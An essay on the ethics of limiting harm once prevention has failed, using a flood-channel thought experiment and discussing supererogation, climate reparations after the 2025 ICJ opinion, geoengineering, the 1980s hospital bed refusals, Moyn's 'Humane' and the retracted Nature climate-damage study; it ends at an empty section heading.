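Horton's solution makes the duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to lose your arms for either child, you may do nothing. But if you are willing to lose them for one, the sacrifice no longer gives you an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you still refuse to save both, you ought to save one, the next best option. It is therefore wrong for the person with the grudge to do nothing, and the argument for leaving both children to die does not apply to them.

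Horton's account has odd consequences. Pummer points out that anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others must have been willing to make it. On Horton's account, not making it would therefore have been wrong, so nobody who makes such a sacrifice does more than duty requires. Horton knows this and thinks that people can still go beyond duty in what they are *willing* to sacrifice. It also seems that a person can be willing to lose their arms and still choose to keep them. Horton would say that this person acted wrongly, but that someone who was never willing did nothing wrong, even though both left the children to die. Edward adds the case of a retired wrestler whose fans pressure him into being willing to lose his arms. It is hard to believe that this pressure could give him a duty to lose them.

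Pummer proposes giving up Horton's principle instead. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Because pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, you may press neither. But if you press one, it seems wrong to let the child lose a foot for no reason. The principle would then imply that anyone who wasn't going to save the foot should let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

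On Pummer's view, an act can be wrong and still be permissible given that you aren't going to do something better:

| Option | With all three options considered | If you are not going to save both |
|---|---|---|
| Save both children | Permissible | Excluded |
| Save one child | Wrong | Permissible |
| Save neither child | Permissible | Permissible |

Saving just one child is wrong only because you could have saved both. If you have ruled out saving both, that comparison gives you no reason to save neither. Muñoz similarly argues in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that what makes an act right is partly how it compares with the alternatives.

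Pummer's solution seems better, mainly because it doesn't make a person's duties depend on how generous they feel. It also sensibly implies that people dealing with the volunteer should urge her to open the gate fully but, if she won't, shouldn't discourage her from opening it halfway.

The puzzle depends on the volunteer being allowed to stay at home. It doesn't arise for the owner, who isn't allowed to, at least if the risk to him is moderate. He ought to open the gate fully and save 600 homes, and if he refuses, he ought to open it halfway and save 300. If the volunteer won't save 600 homes, she is permitted but not obliged to save 300.

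This doesn't mean that people who do wrong must always choose the best option left, however much they would have to sacrifice. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You could keep the promise, break it to stay at home, or break it to save a stranger and lose your legs doing so. If you aren't going to keep the promise, saving the stranger is the best thing left to do, but surely breaking a lunch promise doesn't oblige you to sacrifice your legs.

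But the stranger's danger is unrelated to the broken promise. If your carelessness had trapped the stranger, you would have much less right to complain about the burden of rescuing them. The owner likewise owes the valley more than the volunteer does, because the flood is his fault. Even his duty must have some limit, since it would be hard to insist that he go to certain death to save people's furniture.

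### What is still owed after the best available act

By evening, the channel is open and 600 homes are dry. The owner has done the best he could since the wall gave way, but 400 families have still lost their homes because he neglected the wall. He now owes them a moral remainder, meaning whatever a person still owes after taking the best available action.

People can owe something even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose the diverted water ruined a crop in one of the fields. The crew was right to flood the field, but the farmer should not have to pay for saving other people's homes. The crew or the government should compensate him, and they can do so without admitting fault, though the owner of the dam was at fault.

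Rebuilding a family's house is repair, because it gives back something close to what they had. If the house can't be rebuilt, money can compensate for it. An apology acknowledges that the owner wronged them. A cheque sent with a letter denying responsibility doesn't do that, even if it pays for a new kitchen, but an apology without payment may leave the family with nowhere to sleep. No remedy will bring back a person who drowned or a box of family photographs, though the owner can still say truthfully how they were lost.

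Some people doubt that a debt to particular victims can be a basic part of morality. If only the consequences of an act matter, the owner should spend his money wherever it will do the most good, which might be on poorer families in another valley. Someone with this view can still support making wrongdoers compensate their victims, because this gives other owners a reason to maintain their dams. But most people think the 400 families have a claim on him that other people in need do not, even if paying them would deter nobody.

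### The court's opinion on climate change

Governments have argued for decades about who owes what for climate change. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on the subject. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) reports that the case took two years and a record number of states and international organisations took part.

The UN General Assembly asked the court what duties states have to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they break those duties. The court's answers have the same structure as a contrary-to-duty obligation.

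UNRIC's *Climate* reports that states must prevent serious environmental damage and cooperate in good faith against climate change. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. The standard varies by state. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". More is therefore expected of countries that have done more damage and of those that can better afford to help, which are not always the same countries.

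Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report that if a state breaks its duties, people harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations. The court listed restitution, compensation and satisfaction as forms of reparation. These correspond roughly to repair, compensation and apology, since "satisfaction" in international law can mean acknowledging a breach or formally apologising for it. A state must also stop any ongoing wrongful conduct. Breaking the original duty does not end it, just as Smith still has a duty not to murder after he decides to do so.

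JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) notes that an advisory opinion is not legally binding, but adds that the court's finding that such failures are "wrongful" opens the way to claims. To obtain reparation, claimants will still have to prove the sufficiently direct and certain causal link that the court requires between the wrongful act and the injury.

It will often be difficult to work out how much each wrongdoer owes. If ten dam owners upstream each released a tenth of the water that flooded 1,000 homes, each could say that the flood would have been almost as bad without his water. Morally, the obvious answer is for each to pay for 100 homes. But a court would also have to decide which owners had broken a duty, and how much of the flood came from rain. Similarly, some greenhouse gas emissions were not wrongful, for instance because they took place before anyone could reasonably have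 known of the danger. States will therefore owe less for wrongdoing than the total cost of the damage.

A low-lying island that is losing land to the sea could win its legal case in full and still have only part of its loss repaired, because no state can lower the sea in time to help the people who live there now. The state that did wrong could pay for sea defences or new homes, and admit its part in the damage. It would still owe something for losses suffered while warming was above 1.5°C, even if warming later fell back below that level.

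Governments have also approached the problem without deciding who was at fault. In climate negotiations, "loss and damage" means roughly the harm that emission cuts and adaptation have not prevented. In 2022, governments agreed to create a fund to help vulnerable countries deal with this harm. They later stated that the arrangements rest on cooperation and do not involve liability or compensation, so countries contribute as helpers without admitting that they owe anything.

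A country that has just had a cyclone can ask the fund for money without first proving that a particular state's emissions caused its losses, which could take years. But the size of the fund depends on what other countries are willing to give. If an industrialised country owes reparations, its contribution may help to rebuild a school, but it doesn't acknowledge that the country did anything wrong.

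The fund would be easier to defend if it worked like a county that immediately pays to rehouse the 400 families and then seeks the money from the owner. The families wouldn't have to wait for a court, and the owner would still be held responsible for what he did. Even a state that paid for all the damage it had wrongfully caused would have to cut its emissions, just as the owner would have to repair the dam even after rebuilding the 400 houses.

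## When limiting harm is said to be wrong

Suppose the owner of the dam had dug the channel years before the flood and then announced that he would never repair the wall. Many people would find this objectionable, even though the valley would be safer than if he had done nothing. They might worry that a channel makes people careless about walls, a prediction that evidence could test. But some critics would object to certain kinds of harm limitation even if nobody became careless. They have argued this in disputes about the climate, wartime hospitals and the laws of war.

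### Arming the future

In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen reopened the debate about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the environment on a global scale. He wanted scientists to study whether spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Crutzen thought cutting emissions would be far better, but he had almost given up hope that governments would do it.

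Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the reasoning behind such proposals. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Governments have made little progress on this, and there is little reason to expect that to change soon.
3. If it doesn't change, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
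4. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
5. So people who have to choose between them should choose geoengineering.
6. They won't be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research soon.
7. So scientists should start that research soon.

This is a lesser-evil argument, based on the principle that one ought to take the least bad option when all are bad. Gardiner thinks it leaves out too much. If a child is drowning, nobody should stop to ask who ought to have fenced the pond. But the climate emergency in step 3 is still decades away, so there is time to prevent it. There are also other ways to help the people who might face it, such as stockpiling solar panels or setting up an international programme for refugees.

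Gardiner also objects to the argument's use of "we". The people making the argument belong to the generation causing the emergency, but those who would have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering probably belong to a later one. He thinks that someone who puts others in a terrible position through a moral failure can't just offer them "an evil way out". The present generation might owe its successors a very large compensation fund. It might even have to try risky geoengineering on itself to spare them the choice. It would owe still more if it let the crisis develop for modest benefits, partly because it knew that others would step in.

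The dam's owner would be in a similar position if he told the farmers below that they must let him flood their fields because the wall will fail. Each step of his argument might be true, but the wall will fail only because he refuses to repair it. The farmers could reasonably reply that he has no standing to lecture them about necessity, even if they conclude that the fields have to be flooded.

Gardiner claims that choosing the lesser evil can damage a whole life. His example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis make a mother choose one of her two children to save, or else lose both. She saves her son and later kills herself. Many readers think she did nothing wrong and should not have blamed herself. Others agree that her choice was defensible but think it still marred her life. Gardiner calls such a choice a "marring evil". Geoengineering might be one if it harmed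 innocent people whom the catastrophe would have spared. The generation that made geoengineering necessary would have forced that choice on its successors because it preferred not to deal with the problem it had caused. Gardiner suggests that this could blight the lives of those responsible, and perhaps tarnish humanity as a whole.

He admits that Sophie's case is extreme and that many philosophers reject the idea of marring. He aims to show that the lesser-evil argument isn't decisive, rather than to prove that geoengineering would be wrong.

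### Where Gardiner and Freiman disagree

In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) defends the conditional claim that if people have to choose between a catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. This claim is close to step 5, and it doesn't imply that people will ever face that choice or that research should start now. Gardiner's doubts about whether the emergency will arise, and whether people will have better options, therefore don't count against it. Both philosophers could also agree that the present generation is behaving badly.

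Freiman and Gardiner disagree about the move from step 4 to step 5. Freiman thinks that if there are only two options and geoengineering is the less harmful one, people ought to choose it. Gardiner thinks this might not follow, because other moral considerations could also matter. He suggests two: that the choice would mar a life, and that some acts are unthinkable.

Marring alone doesn't make limiting harm wrong. Gardiner defines a marring evil as one that a person incurs by *justifiably* choosing the lesser evil, so if geoengineering would mar the people who chose it, they would be justified in choosing it. In *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie would hardly have had a better life, morally or otherwise, if she had refused to choose and let both children die. The prospect of marring people is a strong reason not to put them in such a position, but it isn't a reason for them to choose the worse option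 once they are in it.

The idea of the unthinkable is a more serious obstacle to step 5. Gardiner takes it from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described a man for whom it is dishonourable even to treat certain acts as options. Many people would refuse to kill their innocent grandmother, even to prevent a great evil, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong. Gardiner adds the case of a family that expects climate chaos, takes its children out of school and trains them to fight for food. The family might be better prepared than its neighbours, but it would be evading its responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

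Freiman replies that people can't sensibly call geoengineering unthinkable until they know the risks of doing without it. That seems right, because refusing to think about the grandmother harms nobody if the great evil is imaginary, but millions of people could die in a real climate catastrophe. And if the family's children were already starving, nobody would tell the parents it was dishonourable to think about food.

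Freiman also points out that people who geoengineer need not be guilty of anything. They might have campaigned for emission cuts, foreseen that they would lose, and prepared a backup plan. He quotes Preston (2011), who suggests in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* that the failure to cut emissions has already done the moral damage, and that geoengineering might be a serious attempt to make amends. In a note, Freiman describes the philosopher Eric Mack's case of a person who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Mack thinks that this is permissible but that the person must compensate the owner. Similarly, the people who gained from geoengineering might have to pay those it harmed.

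*Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (2015) offers a way to keep much of Gardiner's view without saying that people can be trapped into acting wrongly. Agent-regret is what a careful driver feels after killing a child who ran into the road. She has done nothing wrong, but it would be strange if she felt no worse than a bystander. People who had to geoengineer could likewise be right to do it and still feel agent-regret about those they harmed.

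### The hospitals that refused

In 1980 the US Department of Defense began asking civilian hospitals to promise beds for soldiers wounded in a future war overseas. Military hospitals had about 18,000 beds, and the department wanted 50,000 more. *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982) quotes the standard agreement, under which a hospital would take part in a yearly exercise and provide between 50 and 80 beds if the President declared a national emergency. The department would pay the hospital's regular charges.

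*Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine* (Flower and Jacob, 1982), an article by two activists who opposed the plan, reports that the military wanted "normally occupied" beds within 24 to 48 hours or with no notice. Civilian patients who were not in critical condition would have had to leave, which apparently did not trouble most of the hospitals that agreed. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) reports that 433 hospitals had promised nearly 36,000 beds.

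In September 1981 the medical staff of Contra Costa County Hospital in California became the first in the country to formally refuse. They wrote that taking part "would offer tacit approval for the planning of a nuclear war". Mary's Help Hospital, near San Francisco, withdrew from an earlier commitment because it did not want to deceive the public into thinking doctors could respond effectively to a nuclear attack. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, urged other hospitals to stay out. Others refused for more ordinary reasons. The University of California said the plan would violate state privacy laws and that its hospitals already had emergency programmes.

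Defense officials insisted that they were planning for a conventional war. But John Moxley, the Defense Department's senior health official, said that such a war could escalate to a tactical nuclear exchange and that planners had to consider this, so the doctors had some reason to be suspicious. Still, soldiers with severe burns need hospital beds whether the weapon was conventional or nuclear.

Supporters of the plan accused the doctors of abandoning their patients. AUSA's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, a statement from an association that speaks for the US Army, warned that thousands of wounded soldiers might die untreated and said the doctors had put political goals ahead of soldiers' lives. William Winkler, a general who ran an army hospital in San Francisco, compared soldiers to firemen, who don't choose the fire and must plan before it starts. The president of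 the American Hospital Association said he could not understand how anyone thought refusing beds would deter a nuclear war.

The charge of abandonment is partly unfair. A hospital that refused to sign could still have treated wounded soldiers, and nothing in the refusals suggests that it would have turned them away. But Winkler was right that a hospital with no plan will probably save fewer of them. A doctor who refused to prepare would need a reason she could give to soldiers who might die waiting for a bed.

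She could hardly have refused in order to prevent the war, since 50 beds from her hospital would have been a thousandth of what the Pentagon wanted. The refusals make more sense as attempts to avoid taking part in something wrong and to avoid saying something false.

### Moyn on humane war

In *Humane* (2021), the historian and law professor Samuel Moyn argues more broadly that Americans put so much effort into making their wars less cruel that they neglected to end them. He draws partly on Leo Tolstoy. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei says that armies should stop taking prisoners, because if nobody softened war, people would fight only for something worth dying for.

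Moyn contrasts the Vietnam War with the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Americans learned that their soldiers had massacred villagers at My Lai, many wanted to leave Vietnam. When they saw photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, much of the argument was about how to treat prisoners lawfully. The Obama administration later relied heavily on drones and special forces, with lawyers closely involved. Moyn thinks this cleaner way of fighting made it easier for the public to tolerate a war with no end in sight. He objects that people who might have opposed the wars settled for improving how they were fought, though he doesn't recommend fighting more cruelly.

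Moyn's most disputed example was Michael Ratner, a lawyer who helped prisoners at Guantánamo Bay win the right to challenge their detention in court. Moyn suggested that such victories had helped make permanent war respectable. Lawyers who had worked with Ratner were outraged and replied that he had opposed the wars as well as the abuses, and that his clients had needed someone to defend them.

The wars may also have been less humane than people believed. A New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan, published in December 2021 and based on the Pentagon's own records, found that American airstrikes had often killed civilians because of poor intelligence and faulty targeting. If the public tolerated the wars because it wrongly believed they were precise, the problem was false reassurance, and the remedy would be to tell people the truth.

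The causal claim, that more humane conduct prolonged the wars, is harder still to establish. The United States had ended conscription in 1973, comparatively few Americans were dying, and the government paid for the wars largely by borrowing. Any of these could have made the wars easier to continue, however the army treated its enemies. Cruelty also doesn't reliably end wars early. The United States fought Native American nations for much of the nineteenth century with little restraint. Moyn may be right that public attention shifted from whether to fight to how to fight, but that doesn't show that the wars would have been shorter if lawyers had ignored torture.

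### Complicity

Gardiner, Moyn and the doctors at Contra Costa don't all object for the same reason, and the differences affect what people should do. An objection based on complicity is that by limiting a harm, a person contributes to someone else's wrong.

Complicity can be a good reason to refuse to help if the help is part of how the wrongdoer carries out the wrong. Sidel and Levy's *Physician-Soldier* mentions military doctors in Uruguay who assisted in systematic torture under the dictatorship. A doctor who revives a prisoner so that the interrogators can continue may save his life for the moment, but she also helps them torture him. Treating his injuries after his release does not help the interrogators. Complicity forbids limiting harm only if the helper knows, or has good reason to know, that she is contributing to the wrong, and her contribution is serious enough to outweigh what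 the victim gains.

The bed plan doesn't seem to meet this condition. Soldiers wounded badly enough to be sent across an ocean were unlikely to return to battle soon, so treating them would have done little to keep the war going. Doctors who vaccinate recruits do more for an army. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare*, John Ryle, a professor of medicine at Cambridge, suggested in the late 1930s that doctors could make war "almost unthinkable" by withholding all such services. This could work only if doctors on both sides refused, because doctors who refused in one country alone would mostly help the enemy.

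Sidel and Levy believe that doctors have a special responsibility to refuse to support a war that they expect to be very destructive to health and the environment. They accept that soldiers have a right to medical care, but they don't think doctors can provide it ethically under military control. The editors of the volume disagree, and say it would be unethical for doctors to stop serving in the military. A doctor who thinks a war is unjust can take a middle position by treating the wounded and saying publicly that the war should never have started. If she contributes little to the war and her patient's need is great, speaking honestly in this way seems to be all she is obliged to do about her complicity.

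### Legitimation

Someone can legitimise a wrong without contributing to it, by making it look acceptable. Whether this makes the wrong more common is an empirical question. But the staff of Mary's Help Hospital thought that by taking part they would be telling the public something untrue, which gave them a reason to refuse even if the wrong would not become more common.

This objection would forbid limiting harm only if it were impossible to help without endorsing the wrong or deceiving people about it, and if the deception were bad enough to justify leaving victims with less care. Parts of the bed plan made it hard to take part quietly. Flower and Jacob report that the plan came with a press release and told hospitals that the public would "enthusiastically support" this chance to contribute to national defence. A hospital required to issue the press release unchanged would have had a fairly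 strong case for refusing.

But hospitals could have spoken for themselves. The American College of Physicians (1982) endorsed more public education about the medical consequences of radiation accidents, but said that adequate medical preparedness for nuclear war was impossible. It could therefore help the public understand radiation accidents without suggesting that doctors could cope with a nuclear attack. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982) makes a similar distinction. It objects to plans that claim to soften a nuclear attack on the American population, but explicitly exempts the bed plan insofar as it was only for soldiers wounded abroad.

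A hospital that was free to publish its own statement could have promised the beds and said in the statement that they would be of little use in a nuclear war. If the Pentagon had rejected the offer because of the statement, the hospital would have had better reason to be suspicious than before.

### Lack of standing

The owner who won't repair his wall lacks standing to tell the farmers that they must give up their fields. But his lack of standing doesn't change what the water will do, and if the farmers' neighbour made the same argument, they would have to consider it on its merits.

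Lack of standing therefore almost never forbids harm limitation itself. It does so only if the wrongdoer's taking charge would be a further serious wrong and someone else could limit the harm about as well. Suppose the countries with the highest emissions wanted to decide alone how much to cool the planet, and an international body that included the countries most at risk was ready to decide instead. The high emitters ought to hand over the decision, and probably pay for the cooling. If no such body existed and millions of people were about to die, it would be perverse to tell the only countries with the necessary aircraft not to use them because they were to blame.

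In most cases, then, a lack of standing affects how people should limit harm. The owner should admit that he created the emergency, and he shouldn't present his refusal to repair the wall as something outside his control. He should also offer his own fields before asking for anyone else's, and let the farmers help decide where the water goes. Gardiner's demand for compensation also concerns how people should limit harm, and Freiman could accept it without giving up his conditional claim.

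### Making permanent what should end

Moyn's objection is that limiting a harm can help preserve something people ought to abolish. This rules out limiting harm only if people could end the wrong, the limitation stands in the way, and the extra harm from prolonging the wrong is greater than the harm the limitation prevents. Suppose a brutal war would kill 10,000 people a year for three years, while a more humane war would kill 2,000 a year. The humane war would have to last more than fifteen years to exceed the brutal war's total of 30,000 deaths.

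Some wars do last that long, so arithmetic alone can't defeat the objection. But even if the brutal war did less harm in total, someone would have to justify leaving prisoners to be tortured now to shock the public into ending the war sooner. That would use the prisoners' suffering to persuade other people. A lawyer in Ratner's position has a client who needs help today, and she can only guess how the case will affect the length of the war. She can defend the client while calling for an end to the war at every opportunity.

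The objection is stronger when the permanence is physical, because then it doesn't depend on guesses about public opinion. Gardiner notes that sulphate particles fall out of the atmosphere quickly, while the greenhouse gases whose effects they mask remain. If people used the particles to mask between 2°C and 6°C of warming and then stopped, temperatures would probably rebound so fast that the result would be worse than never having started. A generation that began spraying particles while emissions continued to rise could therefore commit its descendants to spraying indefinitely.

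This is a strong objection to starting a programme without a plan for stopping. It is a much weaker objection to a small, temporary programme that runs while countries cut their emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air, because the warming it masks would shrink. The channel above the valley is easier to defend than either, because the owner can close it at any time and can still repair the wall.

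## How to tell whether harm is really locked in

Opening the channel floods farmers' fields, and the farmers have good reason to accept this only if the wall can't be saved. Engineers can misjudge that, and a crew can lose homes it could have saved either by giving up on the wall too soon or by repairing a doomed wall instead of opening the channel. Anyone who wants to move effort from prevention to harm limitation therefore needs to know how far to trust claims that harm is locked in, and one of the most widely reported of these claims was later retracted.

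### The 19 percent

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, concluded that the world economy was committed to losing 19 percent of its income within 26 years, regardless of future emissions (*The economic commitment of climate change*, *Nature*, 2024). The loss is measured against a future without climate damage, so it doesn't mean that people will be poorer than they are today. If average income would otherwise double from 100 to 200, a 19 percent loss leaves it at 162.

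The researchers began with income and weather records for more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. They compared changes in each region's growth with changes in its own weather, to avoid mistaking Norway's wealth for an effect of its cold climate. Changes in temperature seemed to affect growth for eight to ten years, and changes in rainfall for about four.

They then used projections from 21 climate models to calculate each region's losses in two futures, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions. Until 2049, the losses in the two futures were too similar to tell apart statistically, so Kotz and colleagues called the damage up to that date "committed". Their likely range for it was 11 to 29 percent, and they put the cost at 38 trillion dollars a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

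*Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto*, in the University of Padua's magazine Il Bo Live, reports that a network of central banks and other financial institutions used the paper in its analyses. Gilliver's *Major study on catastrophic cost of climate change retracted* (2025) adds that the World Bank cited it.

### What the critics found

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. The economists Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang noticed that it projected a 62 percent loss by 2100, roughly three times earlier estimates, and traced the difference to Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of being adjusted for local prices. Uzbekistan's economy therefore appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000, and the model used that jump to estimate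 how weather affects the economy. According to Il Bo Live, the projected loss for 2100 fell to about 23 percent once the critics corrected the Uzbek data.

The other critique came from Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, who objected to how the paper counted its evidence. Splitting each country into about twenty regions seems to provide twenty times as much data, but a recession in France hits Brittany and Provence together. Schötz looked at the part of growth that the model failed to explain and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. As a rough guide, the average of *n* equally correlated observations is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

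n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

The original analysis treated the regions as independent, which made its results look far more certain than they were. When Schötz accounted for the correlation between regions, the original paper's most important effect, that of average temperature, was no longer statistically significant.

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of this. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for unusual trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only slightly, from 18.8 to 17.4 percent, but the likely range widened to between 6 and 31 percent. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new cost as 32 trillion dollars a year and says that the core findings hold, though the revision had not yet been peer-reviewed.

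The 500-kilometre limit is open to doubt. PIK says there was very little correlation beyond that distance. But in Schötz's analysis of the original model, regions of the same country that were more than 1,000 kilometres apart were as closely correlated as nearer ones. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objections, because regions in the same economy move together however far apart they are. If he is right, the range of 6 to 31 percent is still too narrow.

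The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Retraction Watch quotes the notice as calling the changes "too substantial for a correction". EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* says most journals would have accepted a correction, but *Nature* wanted new reviews because the global result depended so heavily on one small economy. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors take full responsibility and say they will resubmit.

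Other estimates may have the same problem. Pielke (2026), a critic of this whole field, describes in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* a preprint by Curtin and Burgess that found similar weaknesses in three other influential papers, including results that depended on a few outliers. Even if Curtin and Burgess are right, the loss could be larger or smaller than economists think.

### A large loss and a committed loss

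Most of the argument was about how big the loss would be. Correcting the Uzbek data doesn't show whether anyone could still prevent that loss, because a 5 percent loss could be fully locked in and a 30 percent loss could be mostly avoidable.

The paper called damage committed if its test found no significant difference between high and low emissions. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose world income in 2045 would be 20 percent lower with high emissions and 18 percent lower with low emissions, but the study can detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more. It would find no significant difference, even though 2 percent of world income is an enormous amount of money.

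Oddly, this test also counts more harm as committed when the data are worse. When Schötz corrected the uncertainty, the date when the two futures can be told apart moved from 2049 to some time after 2100. By the paper's criterion, all of climate change's effects on incomes this century would then count as locked in. The sensible conclusion is that the data can't show when cutting emissions starts to protect incomes.

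The word "committed" also covered some human choices. Kotz and colleagues attributed the committed damage to past emissions and "socio-economic inertia", by which they meant the range of future emissions that researchers consider plausible. They did not test what would happen if emissions stopped. PIK's press release, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024), left out the inertia and said the near-term damage resulted from past emissions.

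According to both the paper and the press release, adaptation could prevent some of the loss. Farmers can change crops, and builders can work at night during a heatwave. By "committed", the researchers meant that cutting emissions could no longer prevent the damage, which is a narrower claim than the headline suggested. That narrower claim was reasonable, since emission cuts take decades to make much difference to temperature. But under the definition used here, harm that adaptation could prevent is avoidable, so not all of the 19 percent would have been committed harm even if the number had been right.

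### Warming after emissions stop

Many older estimates of committed warming used the IPCC glossary definition that holds the composition of the atmosphere constant. Under that assumption, the temperature would keep rising because the oceans take centuries to warm through. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) reports an estimate of this kind: total warming would eventually reach 1.31°C if present influences on the climate stayed fixed. Correcting for uneven warming of the sea surface raised the estimate to more than 2°C.

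However, concentrations of carbon dioxide stay constant only if people keep emitting it, because land and oceans absorb some of the gas every year. *CMIP6 climate models imply high committed warming* (Huntingford, Williamson and Nijsse, 2020) describes a world with constant concentrations as one in which sources and sinks of greenhouse gases balance. That is correct as long as the sinks include land and oceans, but a reader could easily think it means that people have stopped emitting.

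If people did stop, the oceans would still be catching up, which warms the surface, but carbon dioxide would be leaving the air, which cools it. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline and carbon*, a preprint from May 2026, measured the two effects in ten climate models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the averages are:

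0.216°C of warming − 0.231°C of cooling = −0.015°C

The near-perfect balance is a coincidence, and it holds only on average. Eight of the ten models show cooling and two show warming, with about 0.6°C between the extremes. An earlier comparison, from 2020, found a range of about −0.3 to +0.3°C. *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions* (Borowiak, King and colleagues, 2025) filtered out natural variability and found a somewhat cooler result, with a median of −0.19°C and a range from −0.44 to 0.04°C.

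Some of the spread comes from how modellers set up the experiment. In the older experiment, emissions grew to well above today's level and then stopped abruptly. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) held emissions near the present rate for a century before stopping them, and the temperature change afterwards, whether up or down, was on average 30 percent smaller than in the older experiment.

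News of more warming "in the pipeline" often concerns the warming expected if greenhouse gas concentrations stay constant. That estimate can rise substantially while the estimate for zero emissions barely changes. In the 2026 preprint, assuming that the climate has so far shown 10 percent less of its eventual response adds about 0.5°C to the first estimate but only about 0.05°C to the second.

Warming after emissions stop may not stay near zero if they stop later, though. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results showing little further change in temperature if emissions stop at 2°C of warming or below. If they stop above that level, most of the models show continued warming. Delay would then do damage both through the extra emissions and by committing the world to further warming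 that an earlier stop would have avoided.

These studies also cover only carbon dioxide. Burning fossil fuels releases particles that cool the planet, and nobody knows exactly how much warming they offset. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity* reports another study in which stopping all human emissions in 2020 still left a 15 percent chance of passing 1.5°C, mainly because of this uncertainty. Holding emissions steady until 2040 and then stopping them raised the chance to 90 percent.

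Other harms follow different timetables. *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss* points out that climate damage can keep growing after surface temperature stabilizes, using the example of oceans that continue to lose oxygen after emissions end. A fishing community could therefore face substantial locked-in damage to its fish even if little further warming is locked in.

### Acting before anyone knows

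People usually have to act while experts still disagree. Suppose the dam has started to leak and the engineers can't tell whether the wall will fail whatever anyone does. A day's work on the wall would save 30 homes if the flood can still be prevented and none if it can't. A day's work on the channel would save 20 homes either way. If *p* is the chance that the flood is locked in, the wall is the better choice when:

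30 × (1 − p) > 20, so p < 1/3

The crew should therefore switch to the channel well before anyone is sure that the wall is lost. If the chance of lock-in is 40 percent, the wall will probably hold if they work on it, but a day there saves only 18 homes on average.

That calculation covers a single day, and the first day on a job usually achieves the most. Suppose four successive days on the wall would save 30, 24, 18 and 12 homes if the flood is preventable, and four successive days on the channel would save 20, 15, 10 and 5 whether or not it is. Assume too that the homes saved by the two jobs can be added together.

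| Chance of lock-in | Best use of four days | Homes saved on average | All four on the wall | All four on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 wall, 1 channel | 84.8 | 75.6 | 50 |
| 25% | 2 wall, 2 channel | 75.5 | 63 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 wall, 2 channel | 62 | 42 | 50 |
| 70% | 1 wall, 3 channel | 54 | 25.2 | 50 |

Spending two days on each job is best if the chance of lock-in is between about 17 and 58 percent, so engineers who disagree about whether the wall can be saved can often agree on how to divide the work. The case for doing both is weaker if a successful repair would make the channel unnecessary, or if either job achieves nothing until it is finished. For example, a half-built sea wall protects nobody, so a town that can afford only one project may have to choose.

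### Giving up too early and preparing too late

The crew has only one day and could make either of two mistakes. If they dig the channel when the wall could have been saved, they save 20 homes instead of 30. If they work on a wall that was already doomed, they save none instead of 20. The second mistake loses twice as many homes, so they should work on the wall only if it is less than half as likely to be doomed as to be savable. When prevention could stop a catastrophe entirely, giving up on it too early would usually do more harm than giving up too late.

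Suppose the chance of lock-in is exactly one third and a survey could establish whether the harm is locked in. With the survey, the crew would save 30 homes in two cases out of three and 20 in the other, or 26.7 on average. Without it, they would save 20. The survey is worth doing if fewer than 6.7 homes are lost by waiting for it, but with a leaking dam the delay could lose more.

Giving up on prevention too early is harder to notice than preparing too late. A town that prepares too late finds out when the water arrives and the barrier is unfinished. But if people give up on a flood wall they could have saved, its failure looks like proof that they were right. Records of past disasters will therefore tend to hide the mistake of giving up too early.

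### Forecasts that people will not act

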